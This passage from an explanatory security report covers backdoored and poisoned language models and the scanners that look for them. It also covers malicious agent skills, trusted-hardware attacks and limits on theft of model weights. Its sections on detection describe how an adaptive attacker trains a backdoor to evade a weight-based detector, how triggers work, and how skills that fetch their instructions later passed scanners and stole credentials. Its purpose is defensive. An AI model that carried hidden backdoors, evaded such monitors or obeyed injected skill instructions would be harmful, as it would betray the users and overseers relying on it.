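Automatic filters can scan everything and would probably catch gibberish, but subtler poison is harder to detect. Lohn describes an experiment in which researchers made almost invisible changes to correctly labelled pictures of frogs, and the model trained on them mistook planes for frogs. Souly and colleagues point out that defenders do have one advantage, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

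### Searching the model itself

Nobody can try every possible trigger, so researchers look for a backdoor's side effects. Microsoft has built a scanner that relies on three. Backdoored models tend to repeat pieces of their poisoned training data when prompted in a particular way. The trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. The scanner collects the leaked text and checks which fragments behave like triggers.

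*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights. This is a good result, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. Each of the 41 backdoors produced a fixed output. The scanner found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models that wrote insecure code in varying forms. Microsoft mentions no test against an adaptive attacker and recommends the scanner as one part of a larger defence.

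*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to detect backdoors without running the suspect model, and tests it against adaptive attackers as well as ordinary backdoors. The method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the trusted model it started from, and looks for words to which the changed weights respond unusually strongly. On two small models, the top-ranked word was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, and the method flagged none of the 6 clean models.

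Khilar then attacked the method. An attacker who knew how it scored words could train the model to keep that score low. The method then identified neither of the two backdoors tested, although both still worked every time and the model's normal accuracy was unchanged. Another attack cut the result to 0 of 16. The detector's success in the ordinary tests therefore depended on the attacker not knowing how it worked, contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle.

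Another approach gives a language model a one-page summary of how the weights changed. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), the reviewing model flagged 85% of the updates that contained one kind of backdoor. The estimated false-positive rate was below 5%, based on 960 clean updates. The researchers designed the summary with that kind of backdoor in mind and did not test an adaptive attacker. Comparing the model's outputs before and after the update worked at least as well and required running each suspect model only a few times. In adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people share separately, this comparison found 41 of 48 backdoors, while the weight summary found none.

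Both methods that read the weights need a trusted copy of the original model. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked in *ToxScreen* what a defender could do without one. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, and assumed that the defender knew which bad behaviour to look for but not the trigger. Their best method tried about 24,000 words one by one and ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 cases.

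That probably overstates how well the method would do in practice, because the researchers included the trigger among the words they tried. Some models also misbehaved in response to almost anything. In one, 97% of random words had the same effect as the trigger, so ranking them was pointless. Some backdoors also have no trigger word to find. One set of models wrote negatively about a particular person however that person was mentioned.

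Tanveer's scanner labelled four of five backdoored models as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious, but it also labelled all 17 clean models as suspicious. It might help an investigator who already has reason to doubt a model, but a company can't use it to identify which models are safe.

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran a programme on this problem for several years. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that inspecting weights works best on small models and much less well on large ones. Searching for the trigger is more powerful but needs far more computing. Nobody has found a way to remove a backdoor and be certain it is gone. The programme also found that ordinary models learn false shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and that attackers can exploit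 these much as they would a planted trigger. A detector may therefore flag a model that nobody has tampered with.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. The proof covers any kind of model if testers can only send inputs and read outputs, but it covers much less if they can also see the weights and training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the original proof for the second case applies to one specific and fairly simple construction. Later proofs, which Khilar summarises, extend to some image models and other deep networks.

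All these proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. An attacker who can only slip documents into someone else's training data has much less control, and Khilar cites an argument that any backdoor planted this way must be simple enough for a defender to reconstruct from the weights. If that is right, detection is more likely to work against poisoned data than against a dishonest publisher.

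### Signed models and component lists

No test can prove that a model is safe, so a company has to rely partly on knowing where it came from. Publishers can sign models with the same tools they use for software packages. The signature covers a hash of every file, including the settings, so checking it exposes a file that someone has swapped on a mirror, or uploaded through a hijacked account without the signing key. A valid signature doesn't show that the contents are safe.

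A component list for an AI system extends the software bill of materials to models and datasets. It might record the original model, each later round of training, and the datasets and versions used. If a public dataset turns out to be poisoned, a company with such a list can identify which of its models used it. But the company relies on the supplier to fill in the list accurately. Lohn points out that a publisher could release a clean dataset alongside a model trained on a malicious one. The company couldn't easily detect this from the weights, and retraining the model to check would cost about as much as the original training.

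### Malicious skills for AI agents

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that tells an AI agent how to do a particular task. If the company's email assistant worked as an agent, staff might install a skill for booking travel or filing invoices. The agent follows the instructions with all its own permissions, so the skill can use any file, account or password that the agent can reach. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, therefore describes installing a skill as handing over control of the agent's identity. It also cites a finding by the security company Bitdefender that, in the first weeks of the popular agent OpenClaw, about 17% of the skills Bitdefender analysed for it were malicious.

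Skills are hard to scan because much of a malicious skill may be plain English. In tests on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills, *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that the scanner from the security company Snyk caught 28.7% of the malicious ones and VirusTotal caught 21.6%. Both raised few false alarms (82 for Snyk and 4 for VirusTotal). Scanners that use a language model to judge a skill's purpose caught more, but they also flagged many harmless skills, because harmless skills also install programs, run commands and request access keys.

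Cisco's scanner is more sensitive. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), it caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. Adding a language model made it worse on both counts: it caught 68 malicious skills and flagged 40 harmless ones.

A scan at installation also can't catch later changes. In June 2026 the security company AIR published a harmless test skill that passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's own count, reached 26,000 agents (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*). The skill sent agents to a web address for further instructions. AIR changed the content at that address after the review, so the scanners never checked the instructions the agents received (Hoppe, 2026, *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*).

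Criminals used a similar delay that summer on skills.sh, a public registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. They copied existing skills under similar names and left the copies harmless until the copies had many installs. Then they added instructions to steal passwords and access keys, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. The registry showed more than 1.7 million installs for one family of these skills, though that isn't a count of separate users. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that researchers had identified, but anyone who had already installed one had to delete it by hand.

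The security company Zenity found the campaign late on 1 August, but the skills had been appearing on the registry's trending list since at least 11 July, according to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*. A cooldown of a few days would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM releases, but it does much less against an attacker willing to wait for weeks.

A better defence is to keep a reviewed copy of each skill and treat every update as a new skill. This works only if the agent runs the reviewed copy. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, describes a flaw that affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. These coding agents let plugin marketplaces pin a plugin to a reviewed version, but did not check that the code they received matched it. A reviewed copy also doesn't protect against a skill that fetches its instructions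 from elsewhere, so reviewers should reject any skill that does.

### What the checks cost

| Check | Main cost | Who can afford it |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors and PyTorch's restricted loader | Some models won't load | Anyone |
| Checking a signature or hash | Very little, if the publisher provides one | Anyone |
| Scanning model files | Staff time to judge alerts | Most companies |
| Component lists | Staff time to keep them current | Companies with several AI systems |
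| Scanning and reviewing skills | Staff time for every new skill and update | Small companies, if they use few skills |
| Searching a model for backdoors | Specialists and a lot of computing | AI developers, governments and some large companies |
| Screening training data | Filtering every document | Organisations that train models |

Scanning agent skills is quick, but reviewing the alerts takes much more work. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe running NVIDIA's free scanner on the 107 skills, plugins and sets of settings that their firm, Workloft, had gathered. The scanner took about 3.5 seconds per skill and raised 276 serious alerts, which they reviewed by hand. None revealed anything malicious, and 269 were false alarms. Some came from skills that quoted an attack phrase to tell the agent to ignore it. The scanner did block 9 of 10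 malicious skills planted as a test. A firm that installs a few skills a year can review its alerts by hand, but one whose staff install new skills every day probably can't.

Backdoor searches are much more demanding. Hughes and colleagues tried 24,000 words on about 150 prompts each, which means running a model roughly 3.6 million times. Khilar's method needs far less computing but requires the original model, about five clean models derived from it, and someone who can interpret the results. A small company can't do this for every model it tries. It is better off choosing a publisher with a reputation to lose and giving the assistant as little access as its job allows, in case the model still has a backdoor.

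## Trusted hardware

Once the company has chosen a model, it needs a server to run it on, and most companies rent one. Encryption protects data on a disk or a network, but an ordinary program has to decrypt data before working on it. This exposes both the model's weights and the mail to the server's operator, as Asad and Grunseid (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

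A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the rest of the machine, including its operator. Cloud providers sell this as "confidential computing". Homomorphic encryption, a purely mathematical alternative, computes on data without decrypting it. But it can be up to 10,000 times slower, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), so it isn't practical for language models.

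A protected language model usually needs two trusted execution environments (TEEs), one in the main processor and one in the GPU, the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic. Intel's processor TEE is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Each protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others. NVIDIA introduced its GPU TEE with the H100 generation, and it works only alongside a protected virtual machine.

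### From start-up to a running model

When the virtual machine starts, the processor calculates hashes (called measurements) of the software it loads. When the GPU starts, its security processor verifies NVIDIA's signature on the firmware (the GPU's built-in control software) before running it, and each piece of firmware then verifies the next. NVIDIA publishes few details of this process, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the sequence by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and an H100.

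In attestation, the hardware signs a report of which code is running so that someone elsewhere can check it. NVIDIA burns a unique secret into each GPU at the factory. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to produce the key that signs its report. A checking program compares the 64 measurements in the report with a list of approved values from NVIDIA. The main processor produces a separate report, which the program checks against certificates from Intel or AMD. Some services handle both reports, such as Intel's Trust Authority, which checks the processor's report itself and forwards the GPU's to NVIDIA.

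The company can now decide whether to trust the machine. It has stored the encrypted weights on the server and kept the key on a separate key server that it controls. The key server sends the key only if the reports match software that the company has approved. If the cloud provider had altered that software, the measurements would differ and the weights would stay encrypted.

While the model runs, the processor encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to main memory, using a key the operator never gets. The GPU can't read that memory directly, so the virtual machine encrypts each piece of data with a key it shares with the GPU and puts it in a staging buffer, an unprotected area of memory that both can reach. The GPU then fetches and decrypts the data. On an H100, the two sides derive 44 of these keys from one shared secret, so that different kinds of traffic use different keys.

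### One query, and who can read it

Suppose an employee asks the email assistant to summarise the morning's mail.

| Where the query is | Who can read it | What the cloud operator can see |
|---|---|---|
| On the way to the server | The employee's device and the virtual machine | Encrypted data, its size and the time |
| In the main processor | Any software inside the virtual machine | Possibly traces of activity |
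| In main memory | Only the virtual machine | Encrypted data |
| In the staging buffer | The virtual machine and the GPU | Encrypted data, some unencrypted control information, sizes and timing |
| In the GPU | Programs that the virtual machine runs there | Almost nothing, because the GPU blocks access |
| On the way back | The virtual machine and the employee's device | Encrypted data, its size and the time |

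The first and last rows hold only if the employee's device checks the attestation and encrypts the query for that particular virtual machine. If the encrypted connection ends at an ordinary web server in front of the virtual machine, whoever runs that server can read everything.

TDX protects a whole virtual machine, so the operating system and every program inside it with enough privileges can read the query. If the assistant copies each prompt to an outside log, the hardware won't stop it. Attestation shows which code is running but, like a signature on a package, doesn't show whether that code is safe.

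Gu and colleagues found that the contents of commands to the GPU were encrypted in the staging buffer, but most of the accompanying information was not. An operator could follow the progress of commands and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. The duration of large transfers also revealed something about their size. The researchers couldn't assess the path that carries most of the model's work because NVIDIA's software for it is closed-source. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

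The H100 does not encrypt its memory. It relies on a firewall to block access from the host, and on the difficulty of probing memory that is sealed into the same package as the chip. To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues read about four million addresses in the GPU's control area. The share that returned a value fell from 7.94% with protection off to 0.02% with it on. The remaining 1,042 addresses have purposes that NVIDIA has not documented. Chrapek and colleagues note that NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, adds encryption of GPU memory and of the links between GPUs.

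### How much slower it is

Protected mode barely slows the arithmetic inside the GPU, but it does slow the movement of data and commands in and out. On a Blackwell B200, Asad and Grunseid found that each command from the processor to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in protected mode. One widely used program for running models sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation, which added more than two milliseconds per step. That delay is large relative to a step that takes the GPU only a few milliseconds, but small relative to one that takes fifty.

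The table gives the loss in throughput, the number of tokens a system produces per second. Differences between studies come from software and settings as much as from hardware.

| Study | Hardware | Model size (weights) | Loss in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 | 8 billion | 6.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 | 14 billion | 4.6% |
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 | 70 billion | None measurable |
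| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | 7 billion | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 7 billion | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 30 billion | 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | One B200 | 8 billion | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, modified software | One B200 | 72 billion | About 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid, modified software | Eight B200s | 229 billion | About 3% |

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, concluded that larger models lose less speed. That fits the explanation above, but their largest model produced only about 2.5 tokens per second, so any fixed delay would have been a negligible share of each long step. A 70-billion-weight model running at a normal speed might lose more.

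Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found the opposite. (They report losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide by the slower figure.) Their larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token, so it may have behaved like a small model. They did not measure where the time went, so they can't confirm this. In their tests, the wait for the first token grew by 21.8% for the smaller model and 27.8% for the larger. Users may not notice such a change, since a 19% increase in Zhu and colleagues' test of the 8-billion-weight model meant waiting 29 milliseconds instead of 24.

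Input length made little difference on one GPU. Zhu and colleagues' smallest model lost 7.2% on texts of up to 100 tokens and 6.7% on texts of 501 to 1,500. Length can matter much more with several GPUs, because they also have to encrypt what they send each other. Asad and Grunseid tested one model whose GPUs shared the work of relating each word to the others, and its loss rose from 9.0% to 14.5% as inputs grew from about 4,000 tokens to 32,000. The loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% for another model, in which each GPU did this work alone.

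Output length mattered more. On eight GPUs, with inputs of about 1,000 tokens, the loss fell from 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens to 1.1% for answers of 2,048. An assistant that reads long emails and writes short summaries would therefore have one of the larger losses if its model needed several GPUs.

The losses of 34–39% came from software that hadn't been adapted to the protected mode. Normally the system copies each finished token back to the processor while the GPU starts on the next. In protected mode the GPU had to wait for the copy. Asad and Grunseid changed the software to copy tokens in the background, which nearly eliminated the loss on one GPU. These changes were not yet standard, so a company that switches on protection without them could lose about a third of its capacity.

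Loading a model into a protected GPU is slow, however well the software handles text. Asad and Grunseid measured loading speeds of 3.5 gigabytes per second into a protected GPU and 51.6 into an unprotected one. This hardly matters if the model stays loaded. But in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) found that throughput was 45–70% higher without protection when they repeatedly swapped several models in and out of one H100.

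A company with a small model and few simultaneous users might not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues found that, for a 7-billion-parameter model, a protected GPU could cost up to twice as much per token as a protected CPU. The CPU lost this advantage as inputs grew longer or more requests arrived at once.

### What outsiders can check on Google Cloud

Google Cloud rents out protected virtual machines, including the kind with an H100 that Wang and colleagues tested. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* examines what a customer can verify about these machines. The essay is by an engineer at Ritual, which builds a blockchain network on TEEs.

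A customer can verify that the processor is a genuine Intel chip with TDX, and that the virtual machine started with the firmware Google intended. Google publishes the compiled firmware and signs its measurements. But it has not published the source code, so outsiders can't rebuild the firmware to check that it matches. They would have to reverse-engineer the compiled version to learn what it does.

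The report also doesn't show where the machine is, so the engineer could run Google's firmware in a basement and get a TDX report that looked just like one from a Google data centre. At start-up, the host supplies tables that describe the hardware. These tables can contain code, which the virtual machine's operating system runs with access to protected memory, and Google publishes no signed reference values for them. Google could therefore put a backdoor in these tables without changing the firmware that customers check.

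Microsoft's Azure signs a statement that a machine is in its cloud, but Intel's hardware report covers a layer of Microsoft's own software, and customers can't confirm that the running copy matches the source code Microsoft has published. Amazon's Nitro system is simpler to verify, but it does not encrypt memory, and its customers have to trust Amazon outright. Customers of both systems therefore still rely on the cloud operator, which a trusted execution environment was supposed to make unnecessary. Both systems do make attacks much harder for outside intruders and other tenants.

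### The 2025 attacks on server memory

A server's main memory comes on removable modules. In 2025 researchers announced three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Memory generation | Cost of equipment | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Protected memory on Intel and AMD servers, which the attacker could read and change |
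| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | A key that signs Intel attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 (newer) | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and secret keys inside a protected AMD virtual machine |

The attacks exploit a shortcut in how server processors encrypt memory. Under a given key, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can gradually learn which ciphertext stands for which value. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers varied the encryption at every write. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel dropped this variation to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

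With TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from a fully updated Intel server, which let them sign a report for any software on any machine, even an unprotected one. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, so they could run GPU workloads without protection and still pass both the Intel and NVIDIA checks. A key server like the company's would have accepted those reports and sent the key to the weights to an unprotected machine.

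All three attacks require physical access to the server. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel and takes three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The Ritual engineer's essay gives about 15 minutes for TEE.fail and up to 45 for WireTap. Guards and biometric locks make it hard for an outsider to reach a server in a large data centre, but a cloud operator already has physical access and control of the kernel. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, mentions maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes of attack.

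The manufacturers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel (2025) declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, for WireTap or Battering RAM. Its later notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), keeps to that position. AMD planned no fixes either, according to its notices *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel also told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption on existing processors with an update.

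Intel and AMD have offered partial remedies. Intel recommends an integrity-checking mode on its newer server processors, which helps against Battering RAM but not against an attacker who only observes memory. After Chuang and colleagues released a bot that produced forged reports with a genuine Intel key, Intel updated its revocation lists so that an up-to-date checker should reject the forged reports. AMD released patches in December 2025 for a different physical attack, although it considered that attack out of scope too, as AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* explains. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the announcement of a talk on Battering RAM, notes that the attack defeats firmware defences that followed the same researchers' previous attack.

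The most promising remedy for existing machines is to prove who has custody of them. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) is Intel's draft standard for this. An operator would sign a statement that it owns a particular machine, and the customer would check the statement along with the machine's attestation. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a similar endorsement by an organisation, on the grounds that closely guarded data centres resist physical attacks better. Such endorsements would expose a machine kept in someone's basement, but would not help against an operator that attacks its own servers.

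### Attacks that need no physical access

Guards and locks also don't stop an operator who attacks through software. In 2026 researchers described Fabricked, an attack that gives a malicious cloud host full access to the memory of virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, according to Tom's Hardware. It exploits how the processor sets up its internal connections at start-up, and it worked every time in the researchers' tests. It also lets the host forge attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software attack, which extracts the root secret behind attestation on Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors.

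Manufacturers can often patch software flaws, but not the weakness in memory encryption. Google reviewed the software behind Intel's TDX in 2025 and found several vulnerabilities, which Intel has since fixed. Customers benefit from a fix only if their key server refuses to give keys to machines that lack it.

Side channels, which reveal secrets through by-products of computing such as timing or the pattern of memory use, are harder to eliminate. For instance, a program that looks words up in a table reads different parts of memory for different words, so someone who sees the pattern may be able to work out the text without decrypting anything. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a research tool of the same name that lets a host trace the memory use of TDX virtual machines in fine detail, and AMD's *SNPeek* covers a similar tool for AMD's own processors. AMD classes both sets of techniques as known and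 out of scope. It has added some protections to its newer processors, and otherwise advises developers to write programs whose timing and memory use don't depend on secret data. This is standard practice for small encryption routines but would be much harder for everything around a language model.

### Reliance on the manufacturer

Every attestation depends on keys from the company that made the chip. For an NVIDIA GPU, NVIDIA installs the secret, signs the certificate, supplies the approved measurements and runs the service that lists revoked certificates. A customer can confirm that a GPU runs NVIDIA's firmware but can do little to check that the firmware is sound, because most of it is closed source.

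The Ritual engineer suspects that Intel and AMD keep copies of the root keys for every processor they ship, but acknowledges that this is speculation. If they do, a government could order the chip maker to hand over the keys and the cloud provider to hand over the encrypted data. In 2023, American authorities issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient from disclosing the demand.

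Buyers of advanced AI chips can rarely switch suppliers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes a supply chain in which NVIDIA designs most of these chips, TSMC makes them, and ASML and a few others supply the chipmaking machines. A flaw or hidden weakness introduced at one of these companies could affect nearly everyone who runs large models. Customers also have to trust whoever handles a server between the factory and the data centre, because an attacker with access to it could tamper with it in a few minutes.

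### A protected model still obeys a prompt injection

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects a model from the machine it runs on, but doesn't affect what the model does with its input. If an email contains hidden instructions, the hardware encrypts them, sends them to the GPU and decrypts them there like any other text, and the model may follow them. The attack on the Superhuman assistant would have worked just as well on protected hardware, because the assistant sent the data out.

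The same goes for a backdoor that was already in the weights when the company approved them.

Protected hardware can even make such problems harder to investigate. NVIDIA disables detailed GPU profiling in protected mode because profiling could leak data. The cloud provider can't look inside the virtual machine for signs of misuse, so the company using the machine has to do that monitoring itself.

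### Chips that resist their owners

So far, trusted hardware has protected customers from operators, but some researchers want to use similar technology to enforce rules on the owners of AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that could report how much computing a training run used, prove which country they were in, or stop working without a valid licence. An auditor could check such a report without seeing the developer's data or weights.

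They argue that rules built into high-end AI chips for data centres would barely affect other uses of computing, because these chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. Chips are also physical objects, so they can't be copied as easily as data or algorithms. Reliable proof of location might also let the United States avoid extending its export controls to more countries, since chip makers could show that their products hadn't been smuggled onwards.

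A limit on a chip may not hold, because the owner has physical access to the chip. Cloud customers can hope that the operator values its reputation too much to tamper with the hardware, but a government that wanted to break a limit on its own chips could keep them in a laboratory for years, with nobody guarding them. O'Gara and colleagues accept that the chips might have to withstand attackers as capable as states, and they list tamper resistance as an open problem. Their report came out of a workshop in August 2024, a year before researchers broke the protection of current servers for less than $1,000.

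An AI chip might resist physical attacks better than a server. The TEE.fail attack used the main processor's removable memory and did not break into the GPU. A GPU's memory is inside its package, and Gu and colleagues think probing it would probably destroy the chip. But an owner with thousands of chips could accept losing some. The packaging also doesn't help if software can extract the secret, as happened with AMD's Milan processors.

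Extracting a single key might also be enough, because the owner could use it to forge reports for other chips until the manufacturer revoked the key. After TEE.fail, Intel knew which key to revoke because the researchers had told Intel about the attack and released their bot publicly, but a smuggler would keep the attack secret.

Better protection is likely to be slow and expensive to develop. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate areas of AI safety and security research. The specialists rated confidential computing as highly important, but did not expect $10 million over two years to achieve much. This is weak evidence because each area received only about five ratings on average. The survey also closed months before the 2025 attacks.

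## Restricting access to model weights

Trusted hardware can hide a model's weights from whoever runs the server. It protects much less against the developer's own staff, or an intruder using a staff account, because staff accounts are authorized to use the model. Developers therefore also limit who can access the weights, what those people can do with them, and how much data can leave the facility.

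### What a thief gains

Someone who steals a model's weights pays to run the model but not to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Generating a thousand tokens from a finished model cost less than half a cent. A thief also needs to know the architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

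Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model without the developer's filters, usage logs and account bans, because these operate on the developer's servers. The model's trained refusals are in the weights, but the thief can retrain the model to remove them.

White-box access also makes other attacks easier, as it did when Lohn fooled an image classifier. Someone who stole the model behind the company's email assistant could privately test thousands of hostile emails on the copy and send only the most effective one.

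### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It then defined five security levels based on the type of attacker each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
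| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | A second login factor, regular software updates |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, tests by outside specialists |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Narrow interfaces to the weights, background checks |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware |
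| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when in public use |

Levels 3, 4 and 5 also require two, four and eight independent layers of defence, each meant to hold even if all the others fail. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to set requirements for data centres to reach that level.

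### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies below level 3.

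RAND meant level 3 to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, not the state hackers in the headlines. Falling "just below" that level is therefore arguably more worrying than being vulnerable to state hackers.

Anthropic's own claim about its security is close to the rating. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Its policy excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders recruited by a state from the threats these controls were meant to stop.

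Some developers may be further behind. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, which would not meet even level 2.

### Fewer people, two approvals and narrow interfaces

At level 3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights, with a limit on the output. At most 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could copy them. Some of the experts said that weights could not be secure unless access was cut to the low tens of people. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

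Two people must approve any change to the code that protects the weights. Making a full copy of the weights requires several approvals, including one from a senior executive. RAND stresses that nobody should be able to bypass these rules, as the second LiteLLM attacker did with stolen tokens. At level 4, RAND adds a wait of at least 24 hours before a change takes effect, so that an intruder who controls several employees' machines can't put one into effect overnight.

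Most staff need to use the weights but not to read them. The narrowest interface takes text and returns text. Researchers who train the model further need more, so RAND suggests giving them two functions that work without exposing the weights. One runs data forwards through the model and returns the final layer's results. The other takes gradients for that layer and returns gradients for the inputs.

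Such interfaces need careful review, because someone could obtain the whole model by repeatedly calling a function that returns only one weight at a time.

Researchers who need to run arbitrary code can use a server that releases very little data, or they can work on an isolated network in a room with no outside connections, disabled USB ports and a ban on phones. The second option relies on people being unable to carry much out in their heads or on paper.

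Limiting access also gives a spy fewer people to recruit. RAND points out that the spy needn't admit to working for a foreign government. For example, he can pose as a campaigner for openness to an employee who thinks the company is too secretive. Level 3 includes background checks on all staff, fresh screening every six months for those with access to the weights, and training in what to report. The training seems worthwhile. RAND cites a US Defense Department report that in almost 40% of cases where a court convicted an employee of taking data, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

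Another level 3 measure is to leave a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server and raise an alarm if anyone opens it. Many of RAND's experts thought this ineffective.

### How long it takes to remove a terabyte

The weights of a leading model take up a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) or more, so limiting outgoing data can help prevent their theft, whereas a password is too short for any such limit to keep it in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker cannot have stolen more than that over the network, however thoroughly they have broken in.

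The time a thief needs is

time = size of the weights ÷ (compression × permitted rate)

where a compression of 4 means that the thief has made the file four times smaller. The table applies this to one terabyte, assuming that the thief can use the whole permitted rate.

| Permitted rate | No compression | 4 times smaller | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |
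| 1 megabyte per second | 12 days | 3 days | 17 hours | 3 hours |
| 50 gigabytes a month | 20 months | 5 months | 5 weeks | 6 days |
| 50 gigabytes a year | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months | 10 weeks |
| 10 gigabytes a year | 100 years | 25 years | 6 years | 1 year |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 71 years | 18 years | 3 years |

The last three rows correspond to example limits from RAND. At level 4, no more than 5% of the size of the weights should leave a protected site each year. At level 3, the limit is 1% a year for researchers who run their own code, or 400 kilobytes an hour from a single server.

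If each account has its own limit, a thief can transfer data faster by using several accounts. RAND suggests that researchers might each get 1 gigabyte a month, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. One account would take 83 years to remove a terabyte, but all 50 together would take 20 months, removing data at 60 times the 1% rate. Quotas for each person therefore also need a limit on the total.

A limit on all data leaving a site removes this advantage, but only at that site. If a developer keeps copies in four data centres, a thief who has broken into all of them can take a different quarter from each and finish in a quarter of the time.

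A thief may not need the whole model. Many large models contain "experts", blocks of weights of which only a few are used for each token, and RAND warns that a quarter of such a model might be dangerous. It advises developers to assume that a tenth of the file or less would be useful to a thief.

### How far a thief can compress a model

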